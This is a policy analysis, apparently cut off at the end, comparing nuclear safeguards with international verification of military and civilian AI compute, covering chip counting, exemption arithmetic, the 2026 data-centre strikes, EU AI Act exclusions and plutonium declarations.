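Most proposals compare AI chips to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) also compares compute to uranium. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, such proposals mainly borrow the idea of controlling a scarce input.

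Uranium is a material that a reactor or a bomb uses up, while a chip is a machine that uses data and electricity to help train a model and can start on another the next day. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, with the data centre as the enrichment plant and the model's weights as the enriched product. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar comparison between monitoring a training run and monitoring centrifuge enrichment.

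*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips, compares enrichment to making chips rather than using them. It matches limits on chipmaking equipment with limits on enrichment technology, and a register of chips with the accounts of nuclear material. This comparison suits export controls, which govern who gets the chips. For military compute, it is more useful to compare chips to centrifuges, because the ministry already has the chips and the question is what it makes with them.

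Ordinary safeguards concentrate on the uranium, because it shows how the centrifuges have been used. An inspectorate that only counted AI accelerators would be like an IAEA that counted centrifuges and never measured the gas. The closest precedent for counting machines is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under it, the IAEA would continuously monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones, using methods that included counting and numbering items (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Iran also had to get approval through a UN channel to import a wide range of nuclear equipment. The agreement worked for some years before the parties abandoned it.

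The comparison with enrichment understates how much civilian work carries over to military use in AI. A state with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done about two thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model by training it a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to Ansari. When a ministry starts from a civilian model, more than 99% of the computing needed for a military version is therefore typically already done.

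### Counting, sealing, sampling and inspecting

Accounts should be more accurate for chips than for nuclear material, because it should be possible to count a stock of 40,000 accelerators exactly. Uranium and plutonium pass through processing plants as gas, powder and liquid, which nobody can measure perfectly. If a reprocessing plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could not rule out a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

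Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a site. The AI equivalent would list a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such a list, although the technical side looks much easier.

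Even a perfect list of AI chips would not show how they are being used. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. At an enrichment plant, the uranium accounts help with both tasks, since missing or over-enriched uranium is evidence of misuse.

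Tamper-indicating seals have a narrower use for AI compute than for nuclear material. They would work as well on a crate of spare accelerators as on a can of plutonium. A seal on a running machine would show that nobody had removed a chip, but it would not detect new software arriving or finished weights leaving over the network. A seal on the power supply of a switched-off cluster would be more useful, because chips cannot train models without electricity.

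Environmental sampling has no good equivalent in AI. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the swabs to laboratories, which can find tiny particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. Baker recounts that samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained man-made uranium particles, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker finds no obvious counterpart to this method in AI.

Ansari suggests electricity monitoring as the counterpart to detecting uranium particles. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, and today's large clusters use far more. But a power reading shows only that a large computer is in use, and a climate simulation can look much the same. Ansari knows of no published study of how often the method would raise false alarms. The inspectorate would also have to record power use while the training was under way. Uranium particles can reveal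 a plant's work after it has stopped, but a ministry that trained a forbidden model could wipe the logs and leave nothing for an inspector to find three months later.

On-site inspection would reveal less at a data centre than at an enrichment plant. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can compare the pipework with the declared design and sample the gas. At a data centre, they could count the chips and check whether the links between them were fast enough for training a large model, but they could not tell by looking whether the chips had trained one. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance from source code, computer hardware or models, so nuclear arms control offers no method to copy.

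### The differences and the replies to them

Switching an enrichment plant from reactor fuel to bomb material takes time and changes what inspectors measure, but a data-centre operator can load new software in minutes and restore the old software afterwards. Belfield argues, however, that developing a leading model is a very physical process. If current trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will use 5 gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Nobody could finish such a run overnight or easily hide it.

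That reply works well for the largest training runs but less well for smaller ones. Ansari cites the research organisation RAND, which found that a developer could in theory have disguised BLOOM's training as 58 separate jobs. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) on machines spread across continents. Those models are well behind the leading ones, and researchers do not know whether training across distant machines can keep up.

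Copying model weights has no nuclear parallel. Diverting plutonium leaves less of it in the store, but when a ministry copies a model, the original stays where it was, and an inspector who checks it later will find nothing wrong. Some security researchers point out that the largest models take up terabytes, so companies may notice an unauthorised copy more easily than a copy of a smaller file. That helps a company watching for thieves, but not an inspectorate when the ministry is copying its own model, and a few terabytes fit on a portable drive.

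A ministry with a secret copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and it needs many chips if thousands of officers use the model at once. Control over chips therefore limits what a state can do with a copied model, even after control over the weights has failed.

Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, and a state that returns it no longer has it. Model weights can be copied, so an inspector could watch a ministry delete a model and have no way of knowing whether another copy existed. Rules for weights would therefore have to work mostly before training finishes.

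Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of their comparison. But Baker points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the supply of uranium, so an inspectorate could follow chips from a few factories.

The leverage from concentrated chip manufacturing may not last. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect other countries to catch up in chipmaking. In Ansari's scenarios, the leverage wears away between about 2032 and 2036. Monitoring built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so the work would have to start soon. A state that already makes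 its own advanced chips could leave the monitoring out.

Accelerators also have many more ordinary uses than uranium. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and that nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI is useful almost everywhere, and they expect its most common military uses to be tasks like decision support.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that imperfect definitions can still work. The United States revised its list of controlled chips in October 2023, and since then buyers have had to smuggle the relevant chips instead of finding legal ways around the rules. Training AI across large numbers of home computers will probably never be practical, so an agreement could cover only data centres. But this does not help much with military compute, because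 civilian and military work are mixed inside the data centres.

Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that having any nuclear weapon, even one old bomb, changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead.

The value of compute rises gradually with quantity, which makes the inspectorate's job easier in one way. If the IAEA misses 8 kg of plutonium, a country may get its first bomb, whereas missing 400 of a ministry's 40,000 chips lets the ministry do only 1% more computing. Inspectors could therefore accept small errors in a chip count that nobody would accept in a plutonium store. But there is no technical basis for where to set the limit, and any limit needs constant revision.

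### How much an exempt stock could do

Suppose a ministry exempts 40,000 accelerators. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100. On average they run at 40% of their top speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, which is about 1.4 × 10^24 a day, or 1.2 × 10^26 in 90 days.

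The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The exempt stock would pass that threshold in just over a week. Some researchers have advised raising it to 10^26, which the stock would reach in 72 days. An inspectorate that copied the IAEA's one-month deadline could arrive three weeks after the ministry had finished a 10^25 run and returned the stock to weather forecasting.

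The stock would look much smaller when compared with the largest commercial training runs. Developers rarely publish their totals, but a common estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 operations. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest runs in late 2026 would take about 3 × 10^27 operations, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The ministry could repeat GPT-4's training in about two weeks, but a run of 3 × 10^27 operations would take it about six years.

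How much this matters depends on which models the agreement is meant to prevent. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling as researchers find better ways to train. A common estimate for language models is that it falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how that would affect the ministry's 90-day run.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Accelerators needed to finish in 90 days |
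|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10^25 | about 13,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^25 | about 4,400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | about 1,500 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10^24 | about 500 |

After three years, a run with the same result would fall below the European threshold. It would need only about 1,500 chips, or half as many if new chips were twice as fast. An exemption for that many chips might have looked harmless when the agreement was signed.

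The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability does. If it fell threefold annually, the IAEA's 8 kg significant quantity would drop to about 300 g in three years, far too little for a bomb. Design makes some difference, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. But a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of metal, so the IAEA has been able to use the 8 kg figure for decades.

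*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel keep revising the compute threshold. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. The experts would add a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

A military exemption from a training limit would have to shrink as the limit falls. Suppose an agreement sets the limit at 10^26 operations and a panel cuts it to a third of its previous level every year, while the defence ministry's 40,000 chips stay exempt. At the start, those chips can perform slightly more operations than the limit in 90 days. Three years later, they can perform about 34 times the limit in the same time. Defence ministries would probably resist automatic cuts to their allowance, so drafters would need to settle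 the formula for those cuts before anyone signed.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a reason to worry less about efficiency gains: developers with more compute also benefit from better methods, so they stay ahead. They can use their stronger models to build defences, and rules would only have to follow the most advanced models as they improve. This is a reasonable answer when a small group has a few thousand chips and the leaders are free to grow. It is much weaker under an agreement that limits the size of everyone's training runs, because the leaders would stop pulling ahead and an exempt ministry would be the only developer that could keep scaling up.

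Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses once it is running. A developer can improve results by letting a model reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Ansari notes that training thresholds miss this and that nobody has worked out a full set of rules for it. A ministry could use all its exempt chips this way without starting a large training run.

### Which parts of the comparison hold up

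Horowitz and Kahn want to drop the nuclear framework altogether. They regard the non-proliferation system as a kind of export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and they see no such input for AI. They prefer to build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and think that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical work.

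Critics of the nuclear comparison are right that AI has far more uses than nuclear material and that its value rises gradually, but their argument about inputs goes too far. Uranium ore is fairly widespread, and bombs are rare in large part because uranium is difficult to enrich. Advanced chips are also difficult to make, and at present fewer places can make them than can enrich uranium. The critics do show that control over chips leaks and may not last, which is a reason to avoid relying on it for decades.

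The civil aviation model does not solve the military problem either. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, does not apply to military aircraft. An AI standards organisation that copied it would leave out military data centres, as would one modelled on the weapon states' nuclear safeguards agreements.

Other critics cited in Hatz's review object that governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Belfield replies that the leading states already agree remarkably well that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. But governments can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about who should give it up, and a government that considers AI a serious military threat has a stronger reason to exempt its own armed forces.

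Baker defends a limited version of the comparison, arguing that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than the verification states achieved in nuclear arms control, if they first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips and start with a small system they can expand. The argument applies only to training on industrial numbers of specialised chips. Rough calculations suggest that inspections to count chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

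In the nuclear record that Baker reviews, safeguards have worked well at declared plants. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The failures came at secret sites in countries such as Iraq, Libya and Syria. This record is only partly reassuring for military compute. Suppliers' records could help to find hidden chips, but the main worry is the misuse of chips at known locations, and uranium accounting offers no model for addressing that.

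Baker's case for counting chips holds up, but the case for checking what they do still depends on unfinished work. Three years later, Ansari found that the tools a treaty would need most were also the least developed, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

Krawec asks which individual IAEA tools could carry over to AI, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The most promising is a public database modelled on the IAEA's collection of news reports, scientific papers and commercial announcements. Researchers could build it without any government's permission and include shipping information on computer hardware. That independence would help with military compute, because the database could expose a data centre that a government had left off its list, though it would reveal little about what happened inside.

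Hatz argues that even if the two technologies have little in common, nuclear history can warn people about rules that would fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. On this view, it is useful to learn that the IAEA's system of accounts would not catch a copied model.

The nuclear precedent is least helpful on timing. Belfield hopes that an AI agency could grow gradually, as the IAEA did after starting with research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield counts thirteen years from the IAEA's founding to its agreement on the model for its inspections. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading AI models grew by a factor of about 350 million over thirteen years.

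## Where a line between civilian and military compute could run

Any agreement that treats military and civilian compute differently needs a rule for telling them apart. Drafters could base the rule on who owns the hardware, where it is, who uses it or what the work is for. These four tests often give different results for the same building, as a war in the Middle East showed in 2026.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

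After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran launched drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone landing nearby damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026). Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. At the end of April, AWS was still telling customers that its Emirati data centres could not reliably support them, as w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reported.

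*Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, described the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. More strikes followed. Iran hit AWS in Bahrain again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran.

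Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran chose the Bahrain site to find out its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). AWS declined to comment. The claim is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account of a near miss, unless the drone was aimed at the building and fell short.

There is no public evidence that the American military used any of the three sites, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security. The military buys cloud services from Amazon, but it generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises another location. If it used the Gulf sites at all, the analysis suggests, it was probably to run AI models rather than store data, because a model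 responds faster when it runs close to the fighting.

Amazon owned the Bahrain site, which was not on an American base, so it was civilian by ownership and location. Iran's claim was about who used the site and for what purpose, and outsiders could not check that.

### What each test would count and miss

An ownership test would count compute as military if the armed forces or an intelligence service owned the hardware. Inspectors could check this from sales records and serial numbers. The test would miss any compute the armed forces rent, and it would be easy to manipulate. If military compute were exempt, a developer could sell its cluster to the defence ministry and keep using it. If military compute faced tighter limits, the ministry could sell its chips to a contractor and lease them back. Drafters could widen the test to cover anything the state owns, but that would include weather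 services and public universities. In China it would also include the large state-owned telecom companies, which sell cloud computing to the public.

A location test would treat compute as military if it is on a military base or another closed government site. Just Security notes that South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and plans in a separate Defense Integrated Data Center, so North Korea's attack on it did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the US Defense Department, which can send them to places with little infrastructure. An inspector could see where a base or closed site begins and ends, though some proposals would go further and keep AI sites away from military bases. But a location test would miss military work in commercial buildings, and it would exempt chips that a civilian developer installed on a base with the army's permission.

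A user test would count as military any work that the armed forces or intelligence services direct, whoever owns the hardware. Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI model there. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025, according to Just Security. A user test would have counted those servers as Israeli military compute, even though an American company owned them and they were in the Netherlands. An agreement would have to settle which state's allowance they counted against. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons is responsible for material on its territory and for material under its control elsewhere, so by analogy both the Netherlands and Israel might have to declare the servers.

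Inspectors applying a user test would need the cloud company's customer records, which may identify the customer only as "the government". Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, was presented as a civilian modernisation project, but critics worried that the military would use it in the West Bank, as New Lines Institute recounts.

A purpose test would classify compute by the work done on it. Just Security gives the example of a data centre that holds only personnel records for civilian park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The army is the user, but the records contribute nothing to military action. A private company that trains a targeting model in the hope of selling it is a civilian user with a military purpose. The test would give no clear answer for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know who will buy it.

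The law of armed conflict also classifies facilities by use and purpose. A lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept (2026) that the legality of a strike on a data centre depends on whether that specific facility was genuinely serving military operations at that moment. Just Security adds that having trained a military model there in the past is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target. A compute agreement could not adopt that part of the rule, because its inspectors would care most about training runs, and the model a run produces lasts long after the cluster is put to other uses.

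### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to five cases. "Military" ownership here means ownership by the armed forces or an intelligence service, not by the state in general.

| Case | Ownership | Location | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory machine for weapons simulation and open science | Civilian, if an energy ministry owns it | Military | Depends on whether weapons scientists count as military | Split by job |
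| Classified government region that a cloud company runs | Civilian | Military | Military, apart from civilian agencies' jobs | Mostly military |
| Commercial cluster that a defence ministry rents for three months | Civilian | Civilian | Military for three months | Depends on the job |
| State-owned company's data centre that also serves the public | Civilian | Civilian | Split by customer | Split by job |
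| Commercial model that a military later adapts | Training civilian; adaptation depends on whose chips | Training civilian; adaptation depends on the site | Training civilian; adaptation military | Training civilian; adaptation military |

The American nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, and do open research as well as weapons work. An ownership test that counted only Pentagon computers as military would therefore classify a computer that simulates warheads as civilian. A location test would exempt the whole machine, including the open science. Under a purpose test, a laboratory that had 10,000 accelerators and used them for weapons work 60% of the time would get an exemption equivalent to 6,000 accelerators running all year. But inspectors could not be there during the weapons jobs, so they would have only the laboratory's word that those jobs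 took 60% of the time and not 90%.

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and the line could run around the classified ones. Kahn writes that the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, while The Intercept points out that the government does not want its classified data mixed with civilian systems. Both can be true because the contract covers work at several levels of secrecy. Only the classified part is likely to have a boundary that an inspector could find. A line based on ownership would put that part on the civilian side and send inspectors into rooms that hold intelligence secrets, which no government would accept.

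A defence ministry that rented 20,000 modern accelerators for 90 days could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, by the earlier calculation for an exempt stock. That is six times the EU's threshold for high-impact models. A test based on who uses the chips would exempt the whole run from monitoring. The chips would then return to civilian customers, and the ministry would keep the model. A developer that had used up its own allowance might ask the ministry to sign the rental contract for it. Tests based on ownership or location work better here because the cluster would stay under inspection throughout.

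On 11 March 2026 a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the data centre held salary data for the Iranian army and the Revolutionary Guards. The strike disrupted the soldiers' pay and, at least for a time, the public's online banking. A user test would count the payroll as military. A purpose test could go either way, because soldiers need to be paid but a payroll is not used to operate weapons. Under a rule like India's for hubs, the soldiers' payroll could exempt the whole bank from inspection.

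Several news organisations reported that the US military used Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic, during its strikes on Iran. Kahn lists intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations among the uses. All four tests would classify the model's original training as civilian, so inspectors enforcing a limit on training could have monitored it. Adapting the model later takes so little compute that a ministry could easily do it on exempt chips. The tests classify computing work and don't cover the transfer of models, so an agreement meant to limit what armies can do with AI would need a separate rule on handing them over.

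In the first four cases, ownership and location tests classify a whole machine or building as either civilian or military. User and purpose tests follow the work more closely, but inspectors must then track shares of a machine that change from day to day.

### How AI rules already draw the line

Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line by purpose. The broadest civil rules on AI contain specific exemptions for military uses, according to the Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025).

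The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments sell, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* states that the exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so a private arms maker gets the same treatment as a ministry. The EU's stated reasons are that national security is the sole responsibility of its member states and that public international law is a better framework for AI in warfare.

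The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the explanatory text before the articles, deals with systems that cross the line:

- If a supplier offers a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to it. The armed forces may still use it for military work outside the Act.
- If a military system goes into civilian use, even temporarily, whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.
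- If the armed forces take up a civilian system, with or without changes, that use is outside the Act.

India's hub rule let it leave a civilian plant out of safeguards because of what stood next to it, whereas the EU AI Act covers a system if any of its intended purposes is civilian. The law of armed conflict is closer to India's rule. According to Just Security, the prevailing view is that a building that serves military operations becomes a lawful target as a whole. When judging whether an attack was proportionate, the United States and Israel would not count damage to the civilian servers inside, but the International Committee of the Red Cross would.

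Purpose can still be hard to determine under the AI Act. The Act covers police work but not national security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes the difficulty of separating national from public security in practice. An agency that tracks terrorists may use the same software for both.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international human rights law. It excludes national defence entirely. According to the European Commission (2025), it also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. SecurityWeek objects that in tense times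 a government can call almost anything national security. For compute, the research exclusion could be a bigger problem. Developers train a model before they release it, so an agreement that copied this clause could exempt most large training runs, military or not.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would cover only civilian AI. It would certify countries whose regulation met minimum standards. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

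They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. Companies led the field, with about $47 billion of American private investment in 2022 against about $3 billion from the US government. Civilian regulation already looked feasible. Arms control is slow and often fails, so it should not delay everything else. They consider military AI urgent too and want governments to work on it in parallel. They also expect civilian rules to influence armies indirectly, since most military technology depends on civilian supply chains. The reported use of Claude in the Iran war fits that expectation.

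Their definition of civilian AI is less settled. It excludes only systems built at the state's direction for its armed forces, spy agencies or similarly sensitive work. Under that wording, a company's model stays civilian even after an air force starts using it to pick targets. But the authors also say that the distinction depends on the "application context", which would make the same use military. The status of a model that a contractor trains for an army is also unclear, because a contract may or may not count as state direction.

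The organisation would not have to settle such cases, because national regulators would deal with companies. It would judge whether a country's regulator met the standard, and the country would decide which projects the regulator oversaw. That is practical for consumer safety, but between rivals it would leave each government to certify that its own secret projects were military. In a shorter piece, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they expect state military and intelligence systems to need a different approach.

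### Why it matters for inspection

Nuclear safeguards mostly exclude military activity by facility. In the United States, the government and the IAEA both know in advance which facilities are listed as open to inspection. Inspectors do not need to know what the government does at excluded sites. The government cannot temporarily declare a listed reactor military, although it can remove the reactor from the list.

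If military jobs were exempt from inspection because of their purpose, an inspector could not check a claimed exemption without risking a breach of it. Suppose she visits a commercial data centre and finds 8,000 accelerators running a job that the operator says is military. She can test the claim only by looking at the job, which she has no right to do if the claim is true. The operator could make the same claim about any job on any day and drop it after she leaves.

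The EU can use a purpose rule because its regulators supervise companies that want to sell products in Europe, and courts can settle disputes about what a product is for. A treaty between military rivals would have no court with access to both sides' secrets.

Technical methods would not remove this problem. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at data centres now, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but telling one kind of job from another is much harder. One method is to re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot join a large training run. These methods are for detecting large training runs and would not show whether a run was for an army or a hospital, and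 a general-purpose model could serve both.

If the main aim is to prevent very large training runs, the simplest agreement would apply the same limit to everyone, whatever the purpose of a run. If governments insist on a military exemption, a rule based on facilities would be easier to inspect than one based on purpose, but it would need the AI Act's condition that use be "exclusively" military. A site would be exempt only if the armed forces or intelligence services were its sole users and the state had declared it before the chips arrived. Sites shared with other users would stay under inspection.

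Under that rule, the classified cloud region could be exempt if civilian agencies moved their jobs elsewhere. The rented cluster and the state-owned company's data centre would stay under inspection. The laboratory would have to move its open science to another computer or let inspectors see the machine. Inspectors would monitor the commercial model's original training, but not its adaptation on exempt chips. They would also need some assurance that outsiders were not using the exempt sites remotely, which is harder to check than a physical boundary.

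Armed forces would lose some flexibility. Israel has argued that state data centres alone could not provide the computing power and storage it gets from large technology companies. Governments in its position would have to choose between renting computing power under inspection and buying their own chips. But states already have a legal reason to separate civilian and military computing, because the law of armed conflict requires them to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. Just Security suggests keeping military work out of data centres that serve civilians, or at least out of those that hold health or banking data.

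The risk of attack could also discourage governments from exempting too much. A declared list of military data centres would help an enemy choose targets, so a government might hesitate to list its largest commercial sites there just to avoid inspectors. The American safeguards agreement lacks this deterrent because the United States does not have to name the sites it leaves out.

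## Declaring and checking military compute without exposing secrets

A government can reveal how much military compute it holds without giving an enemy a list of targets. The United States and Britain have both published totals for their military plutonium, although the NPT did not require them to. Engineers have built instruments that check secret weapon parts without revealing their design, and the treaty banning chemical weapons lets inspectors onto military bases.

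### Publishing totals

In December 1997, nine countries told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines for managing plutonium. They were Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA published their notes in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (INFCIRC/549, 1998). Each country committed to publishing its civilian plutonium stocks, normally once a year.

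The IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America* (2023) gives the American figures for the end of 2022 in two short tables, one for separated plutonium and one estimating the plutonium in spent fuel. The government rounds its figures for separated plutonium to the nearest 100 kg, or about twelve significant quantities, so enough for several bombs could go missing without changing the report.

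The report lists 49.2 tonnes of separated plutonium that the United States no longer needs for national security. Most of it is probably still in weapon components, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The "civilian" declaration therefore largely covers bomb parts that IAEA inspectors could not measure in the ordinary way because their design is secret.

No inspector checks these reports as a whole, but some of the figures can be compared. Japan reports holding 21.7 tonnes of plutonium in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France, which is consistent with the 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium that Britain reports and the 14.45 tonnes that France reports. Countries can also stop reporting. By March 2026 China had not filed a report for any year after 2016, and the United States had skipped 2023.

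China and Russia said from the start that they would report former military plutonium only after moving it to peaceful use. The United States has also published its military stock. It reported 99.5 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, including a combined 66.1 tonnes for the weapons stockpile and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. Combining the two probably protected weapon designs, because anyone who knew the amount of plutonium in the stockpile alone and the number of warheads could work out the average per warhead.

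According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the 1994 account also contained 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities, of "inventory differences", the gap between the plutonium recorded in the books and the plutonium found at the plants. Decades of imperfect measurement could explain much of this gap, but the gap means that even an honest government may not know exactly how much plutonium it has.

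The US plutonium inventory had fallen to 95.4 tonnes by September 2009, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States releases an update of its plutonium inventory* (2012). Most of the fall came from reclassifying residues at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, as waste. The combined figure for Pantex and the stockpile rose to 67.7 tonnes, so the lower total was not a sign of disarmament.

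In 1998 Britain disclosed that it held 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium outside safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998). The government had decided that it no longer needed to keep these totals completely secret. It also decided to put 4.4 tonnes of the plutonium under safeguards, leaving 3.2 tonnes, or 400 significant quantities, for defence. Spare highly enriched uranium from weapons went to the submarine programme and stayed outside safeguards.

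Besides the count that a rule like paragraph 14 would require, a defence ministry could publish the combined speed of its accelerators as one rounded figure covering both the armed forces and the intelligence services. It would have to report more than once a year, because it could double its compute in a few months, whereas the American plutonium total changed by about 4% in 15 years.

### How an information barrier works

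Inspectors sometimes need to know one fact about an object they are not allowed to see. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron readings, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

Plutonium parts from dismantled warheads posed a harder problem, because a detailed radiation measurement can reveal how a weapon works. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to inspect such parts. Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no answer. It works as follows:

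1. The state seals the plutonium part in a container, so that inspectors never see its shape.
2. The parties agree on simple questions in advance, such as whether the container holds more than 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium.
3. An operator puts the container into an instrument that counts neutrons and records gamma rays. The neutrons indicate how much plutonium-240 is inside, and the gamma rays give its ratio to plutonium-239.
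4. A computer in a shielded cabinet combines the readings. With 150 g of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, it would calculate 2.5 kg of plutonium-239, or about 2.65 kg in all.
5. The computer turns on a green light if the answer is yes and a red one if it is no, then erases the readings. If anyone opens the cabinet during a measurement, the power cuts out.

The state has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that its green light is genuine, so neither can simply bring its own. The usual solution is to design the instrument together, build several copies and let the inspectors pick some at random to take apart. Inspectors can also test it on unclassified plutonium, with all the readings visible.

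In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a prototype to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component. Russian and American laboratories later completed another instrument and demonstrated it at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, in 2009. The three parties had already ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002. By that point they had largely worked out the technical approach and drafted a model agreement, but no state had signed one.

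The obstacles at that stage were mainly political. New governments in Washington and Moscow were less interested in the project, and the two sides had not settled which material to submit. The model agreement was also meant to keep the plutonium out of weapons permanently, whereas the voluntary-offer agreements let a weapon state take material back.

The device could not detect every diversion. If a part contained 4 kg of plutonium and the threshold was 2 kg, someone could remove 1.5 kg before the measurement and still get a green light. The device also could not detect plutonium that the state had not submitted for measurement.

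### Inspectors at chemical weapons sites

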